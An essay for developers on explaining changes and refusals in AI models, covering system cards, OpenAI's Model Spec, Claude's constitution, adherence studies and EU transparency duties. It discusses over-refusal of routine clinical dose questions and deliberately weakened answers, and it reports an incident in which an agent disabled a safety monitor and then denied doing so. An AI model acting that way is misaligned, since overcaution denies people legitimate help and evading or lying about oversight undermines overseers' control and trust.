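Developers can prepare for the cutoff by running a fixed set of requests many times and saving the answers. Saved answers are becoming more important because other evidence is disappearing. For example, GPT-6 Astra doesn't return log-probabilities, so developers can't use the cheapest method to detect changes in it.

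### System cards

A system card gives a baseline for how a model behaves on a particular day and with particular settings. Anthropic's card for Fable 5 is unusually useful because it compares the model with Mythos 5, showing how much the safeguards reduce performance on each kind of task. A clinic would want the same comparison for medical questions.

A reported change in a model's behaviour is much less useful without the starting rate. In 2025, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Flash did 4.1% worse than its predecessor at keeping text answers within Google's guidelines. A developer can't tell from that figure alone whether it means one more bad answer in 25 or one more in 2,500.

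Cards also go out of date while the model's name stays the same. If a vendor makes a classifier stricter in October, a refusal rate measured in June no longer describes what developers will see.

### How the Model Spec and Claude's constitution treat refusals

The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec tells models to obey users and developers unless a request falls into specific categories that call for refusal or "safe completion", in which the model gives whatever help is safe instead of declining. OpenAI had adopted safe completion as its refusal style the month before. It makes models more useful, but a partial answer is harder to find in a log than a flat refusal.

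OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which introduced the February 2025 edition, says OpenAI intended the section on limits to cover every reason its models should refuse a request. If it did, a developer could conclude that any refusal without a listed reason was a mistake.

A refusal that matches nothing in OpenAI's public Model Spec is probably unintended, but the developer can't be certain. Later editions support that conclusion less well than earlier ones. OpenAI notes that the public text may not include every detail, although it is "fully consistent" with the behaviour OpenAI wants. Rules can also come from more detailed policies, or from system messages the developer may not know about.

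When a model can't follow an instruction, the October 2025 edition requires it to say so and attempt the rest, with an exception for confidential information. OpenAI added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" in August 2026. According to 日本時事新聞, the October 2026 edition also forbids unsupported explanations of what a model has stored, deleted or forgotten. If the clinic's assistant tells a nurse that it "deleted" a child's weight when the harness had failed to send it, that explanation is a separate fault from the harness's failure.

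OpenAI promises developers less openness about its changes to model behaviour than it promises ChatGPT users. In the October 2025 edition of its Model Spec, OpenAI commits to further transparency when it significantly adapts a model's behaviour, for example through system messages or because of local laws. This commitment is among the principles for OpenAI's own consumer products and doesn't cover the API.

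Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026. It explains Anthropic's priorities and reasons at length and contains only a short list of absolute prohibitions. Under it, Claude should be a "transparent conscientious objector", which means it can decline all or part of a task without giving its reasons, but should make clear that it isn't helping. Claude shouldn't give a deliberately weakened answer while implying that it is doing its best. The constitution also treats unhelpful answers as having real downsides, not as a safe default. The hidden safeguard that Anthropic briefly applied to Fable 5 was hard to reconcile with these principles, even though Anthropic, not Claude, chose to weaken the answers.

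Google's policy guidelines for its Gemini app are much shorter and mostly list kinds of content the app should avoid. They are for a consumer product, so developers who use Gemini through the API can conclude less from them.

### One question, two texts

Suppose a nurse asks a clinic's AI assistant for the highest safe daily dose of paracetamol for an 18-kilogram child, and for the amount at which an overdose becomes dangerous. Clinics routinely deal with both questions, but someone planning harm could also ask the second.

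| Reply | Under the Model Spec | Under Claude's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Answers both parts accurately | Intended | Intended |
| Gives the daily limit and openly declines the rest | Could be a safe completion | Could be reasonable if nothing identifies the user as a nurse |
| Declines everything and gives no reason | Probably unintended, unless an unpublished policy applies | Probably too cautious, though Claude may withhold its reason |
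| Gives a vague answer and implies that it is complete | Unintended | Unintended |
| Gives the wrong limit | A failure, and the text can't show why | A failure, and the text can't show why |

The second row depends most on context. In a very similar example in Anthropic's constitution, Claude might give more latitude to someone asking about maximum doses if it has good evidence that the person is a doctor. The constitution also warns that people may pretend to be doctors to get around restrictions. The clinic's system prompt therefore affects both how Anthropic intends the model to behave and how it does behave.

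With either vendor's model, the developer's next step is to add a line saying that the users are clinic staff and run the question again. If the model still declines the routine half, the developer has good reason to report an over-refusal. A reply that fits the last row needs the ability tests instead, because a vendor's description of intended behaviour can't show whether the model misread a label or made an arithmetic mistake.

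### Detailed rules or judgment

OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values because models increasingly act in situations that their instructions don't address. OpenAI explained that models need to understand people's intentions well enough to use good judgment in those situations, while remaining under human oversight. It also warned against too much judgment, saying that a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants could become paternalistic (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*).

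Anthropic says in its constitution that rules are more predictable than judgment and make violations easier to identify, but it prefers judgment in most cases because rules can't anticipate everything. It is also concerned that a model may learn a broader lesson from a narrow rule. If Anthropic trained Claude to recommend professional help in every emotional conversation, even when this didn't serve the person, Claude might learn that protecting itself matters more than helping.

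The drawback is that developers will find some behaviour harder to classify. A single reply can show that a model broke a simple rule, but several different replies may be consistent with a value. In an example from the new Model Spec, a user who once asked the model not to let them order sweets on impulse now wants a chocolate lava cake. Placing the order at once and flatly refusing are both violations. The model should ask whether this is a deliberate exception. A developer who read only the latest message would see nothing wrong with placing the order, so they need the earlier request to recognise the fault.

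Mowshowitz compared the editions, however, and found them similar in philosophy and in practice. The Model Spec still consists of principles and rules for action, whereas Claude's constitution puts more weight on character. Most of the rules are still defaults that users and developers can change, as Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, also reports. Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't show what OpenAI wants in difficult cases. That is a bigger problem for diagnosis than the new headings, because developers rarely need a specification for easy cases.

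The public Model Spec now gives less guidance on style than on any other subject. The August edition included instructions to use Markdown, a simple way of marking headings and tables, and to keep spoken answers short. OpenAI removed most such guidance in October and deliberately left many details to users' preferences. If the clinic's assistant stops putting doses in a table, its developer can no longer cite a line in the Model Spec, but could probably bring the table back by adding one sentence to the system prompt.

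Other defaults are still clear enough to judge a model's behaviour against. According to Newsroom America, a model should still approach questions objectively and shouldn't adopt a view merely because it thinks the user wants to hear it. An assistant that agrees with a nurse's mistaken figure of 12 ml is therefore clearly at fault under the new text too.

OpenAI also changed how it groups failures. The October 2025 edition separated pursuing the wrong goal, perhaps because the model misunderstood the task, from understanding the task but carrying it out badly. The new edition puts both under failures that originate with GPT. Mowshowitz would have kept them separate. Developers have reason to do the same, because a clearer prompt may fix a misunderstanding but won't help much if the model can't do the arithmetic the task requires.

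### Whether models follow their specifications

*SpecEval* (2025) tested models against the published guidelines of the companies that made them. The method splits a specification into separate statements and has a model write prompts that test each one. A model from the same company as the tested model then judges whether the answers comply. This is a minimal standard, since a company's models should at least follow its rules as judged by its own model. The audit covered more than 100 statements and 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba.

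Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 84% on an earlier version of Claude's constitution, and GPT-4.1 averaged 79% on the Model Spec. The paper calls Anthropic's models the most adherent. But the scores come from different texts and judges, so an easier text or a more lenient judge could explain the five-point gap.

The results by subject are more useful to a developer. GPT-4.1 scored lower on avoiding political manipulation and on giving regulated advice, which matters to anyone building a medical product. OpenAI's models did better at avoiding judgmental refusals and at presenting a range of political opinions.

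If about a fifth of GPT-4.1's answers to test prompts fell short of its specification, a reply that contradicts it is poor evidence of a secret policy. The model may not have learned the rule. The prompts were written to test the rules, so ordinary use probably produces fewer violations.

Specifications can also be at fault. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), Jifan Zhang and colleagues generated scenarios in which a model had to choose between two legitimate values. They gave the scenarios to 12 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI and scored how strongly each answer favoured each value. The models differed substantially in more than 70,000 scenarios.

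Zhang and colleagues found that frequent violations of OpenAI's Model Spec were 5 to 13 times as common in scenarios where OpenAI's own models disagreed strongly. Some of these scenarios exposed principles that contradicted each other, and others exposed ambiguous wording. The models used as judges agreed only moderately about which answers complied. If judges can't agree on what the spec requires, a developer can't use it to prove that a refusal was unintended.

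Ranking objectives or instructions can settle some conflicts between them in advance. An early edition of OpenAI's Model Spec had general objectives that included assisting users, benefiting humanity and reflecting well on OpenAI. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, Mowshowitz suggested that OpenAI rank these objectives and make clear which ones could veto the others. The October 2025 edition ranked instructions by their source. It also told the model to default to inaction when two of its highest-level principles conflict, so OpenAI intended some refusals that no single principle would have required.

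Both studies tested models that vendors have since replaced. The more recent evidence includes a report of one incident but no figures on how often such incidents happen. According to Constantin, a week before the October 2026 edition was published, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had disabled a safety monitor and later claimed that it hadn't. The new edition forbids evading oversight and hiding relevant information. It also requires models to treat the side effects of their actions as real even if a task looks like a test, so that evaluations reflect how models behave in use. If models follow that rule, developers' own tests should become more reliable too.

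### The European duty to inform developers

The European Union's AI Act entitles developers to some of this information. Article 53(1)(b) requires the provider of a general-purpose model to supply and update documentation for companies that intend to build the model into their own AI systems. The documentation must give these companies a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and enable them to meet their own duties under the Act.

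Annex XII sets the minimum contents:

- the tasks the model is meant for, and the kinds of system that can use it
- the acceptable use policy and the licence
- the release date and methods of distribution
- the architecture and number of parameters
- the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs
- the software, tools and instructions needed to integrate the model
- the type and origin of the data used for training, testing and validation, where applicable.

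The list doesn't include refusal rates, safety classifiers, fallback models or changes in default settings, so a vendor could supply every item on it without helping the clinic's developer explain a refusal.

The duty can arguably be read more broadly. A model that declines most questions about laboratory biology has a limitation, and "up to date" documentation should arguably record new limitations. A vendor could reply that a classifier is separate from the model, and that the article protects trade secrets. The broader reading seems reasonable for large and lasting restrictions, since a developer who doesn't know about them doesn't understand the model's limitations. Applying the article to every threshold adjustment is much harder to justify.

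Regulators can get more information about models than developers can. Under Annex XI of the EU AI Act, vendors of the most powerful models must document their evaluation results, adversarial testing and adaptations such as alignment training. That documentation is for the EU's AI Office and national authorities, and Article 53(1)(b) doesn't entitle developers to see it.

A voluntary code of practice may help developers more in individual cases. Companies that sign its transparency chapter, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agree to answer developers' requests for further information needed to understand a model's capabilities and limitations, normally within 14 days. The clinic's developer could ask whether a snapshot restricts questions about children's doses. The vendor could still withhold confidential details, but even a yes or no would save days of testing.

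The duty has applied to newly released models since August 2, 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission gained powers to enforce it in August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Vendors have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025. Models released under a free and open-source licence are exempt from this duty unless they are powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

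### The transparency index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies on 100 indicators. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic scored 46, Google 41 and OpenAI 35. The average for all 13 companies was about 41, down from 58 in 2024. The fall may partly reflect revised criteria and a different group of companies.

The total score is a poor guide to how easily a developer can diagnose a fault, because many of the points are for disclosures about training data, computing power and a model's effects on society. The index's original list included indicators for a versioning protocol, a change log and a deprecation policy. But a company earns these points mostly for having the document, and a changelog can contain very little, as the entries for `chat-latest` show.

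### What vendors could add

System cards would be more useful if they reported results by subject and separated the questions a classifier blocked, those the model declined, and those it attempted. Suppose two models each score 60% on a test of medical questions. One attempts every question and gets 60% right, while the other attempts 65% and gets 92% of those right. A clinic can't tell from the overall score whether it needs a more capable model, as in the first case, or better access or a better prompt, as in the second.

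Vendors could go further and publish scores with the safeguards removed, giving exact figures for ordinary subjects and broad ranges for dangerous ones. These scores would show attackers which models are worth breaking into. That is of some concern in biology and cybersecurity, although Anthropic has already published such scores for Mythos 5's ability to exploit software flaws. It matters very little for children's doses or tax returns.

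Estimating how many of a classifier's flags are false positives would take less work than vendors might suggest. A vendor could have experts review a random sample of 400 flagged requests. If 240 turned out to be harmless, the vendor could estimate that about 60% of all the classifier's flags were mistakes, give or take five percentage points. At five minutes per request, the review would take about 33 hours.

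The vendor should also publish how often the classifier flags requests. If it flags one request in 1,000 and 60% of those flags are mistakes, it wrongly flags about 0.06% of all traffic. Publishing only one of these percentages could easily mislead people, because 60% suggests a bad classifier and 0.06% a minor nuisance.

Privacy is a better objection than cost. Some customers' agreements prevent a vendor from keeping their requests, and hospitals and security firms may be more likely than others to insist on such terms. A sample without these customers' requests could miss many of the false positives that matter most. Reviewers will also disagree about borderline requests, so a vendor would need to publish the standard its reviewers used.

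A behaviour changelog would record each change the vendor made and how it affected the model's behaviour. Before and after each update, the vendor could run a fixed set of harmless requests and publish the refusal rate, the average length of answers and the share of tasks completed. OpenAI's entry about thinking times includes the dates, the affected settings and an admission of the mistake, but it would have been much more useful with measurements.

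Vendors change their systems too often to write a full report each time, but they could write one when a change passes a set threshold, such as a shift of half a percentage point in the refusal rate. They would also have to keep some of the test requests private, or they might train models to do well on the published ones. Competitors would learn something about a vendor's weak points, though probably no more than they could by running their own tests.

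The strongest objection to announcing classifier changes is that attackers would know when to try again. Announcing them a month late would reduce that risk. Developers would get no help on the day a problem began, but they could later match it to a change and stop looking for a fault in their own code.

OpenAI could improve its disclosure without any new tests by extending to API customers its promise to be open about significant changes made through system messages. It wouldn't have to reveal the messages' text. A developer who knew that OpenAI had begun adding a message about medical questions on a certain date would have a good explanation for refusals that started that day, and could ask OpenAI about it before rewriting the clinic's prompt.
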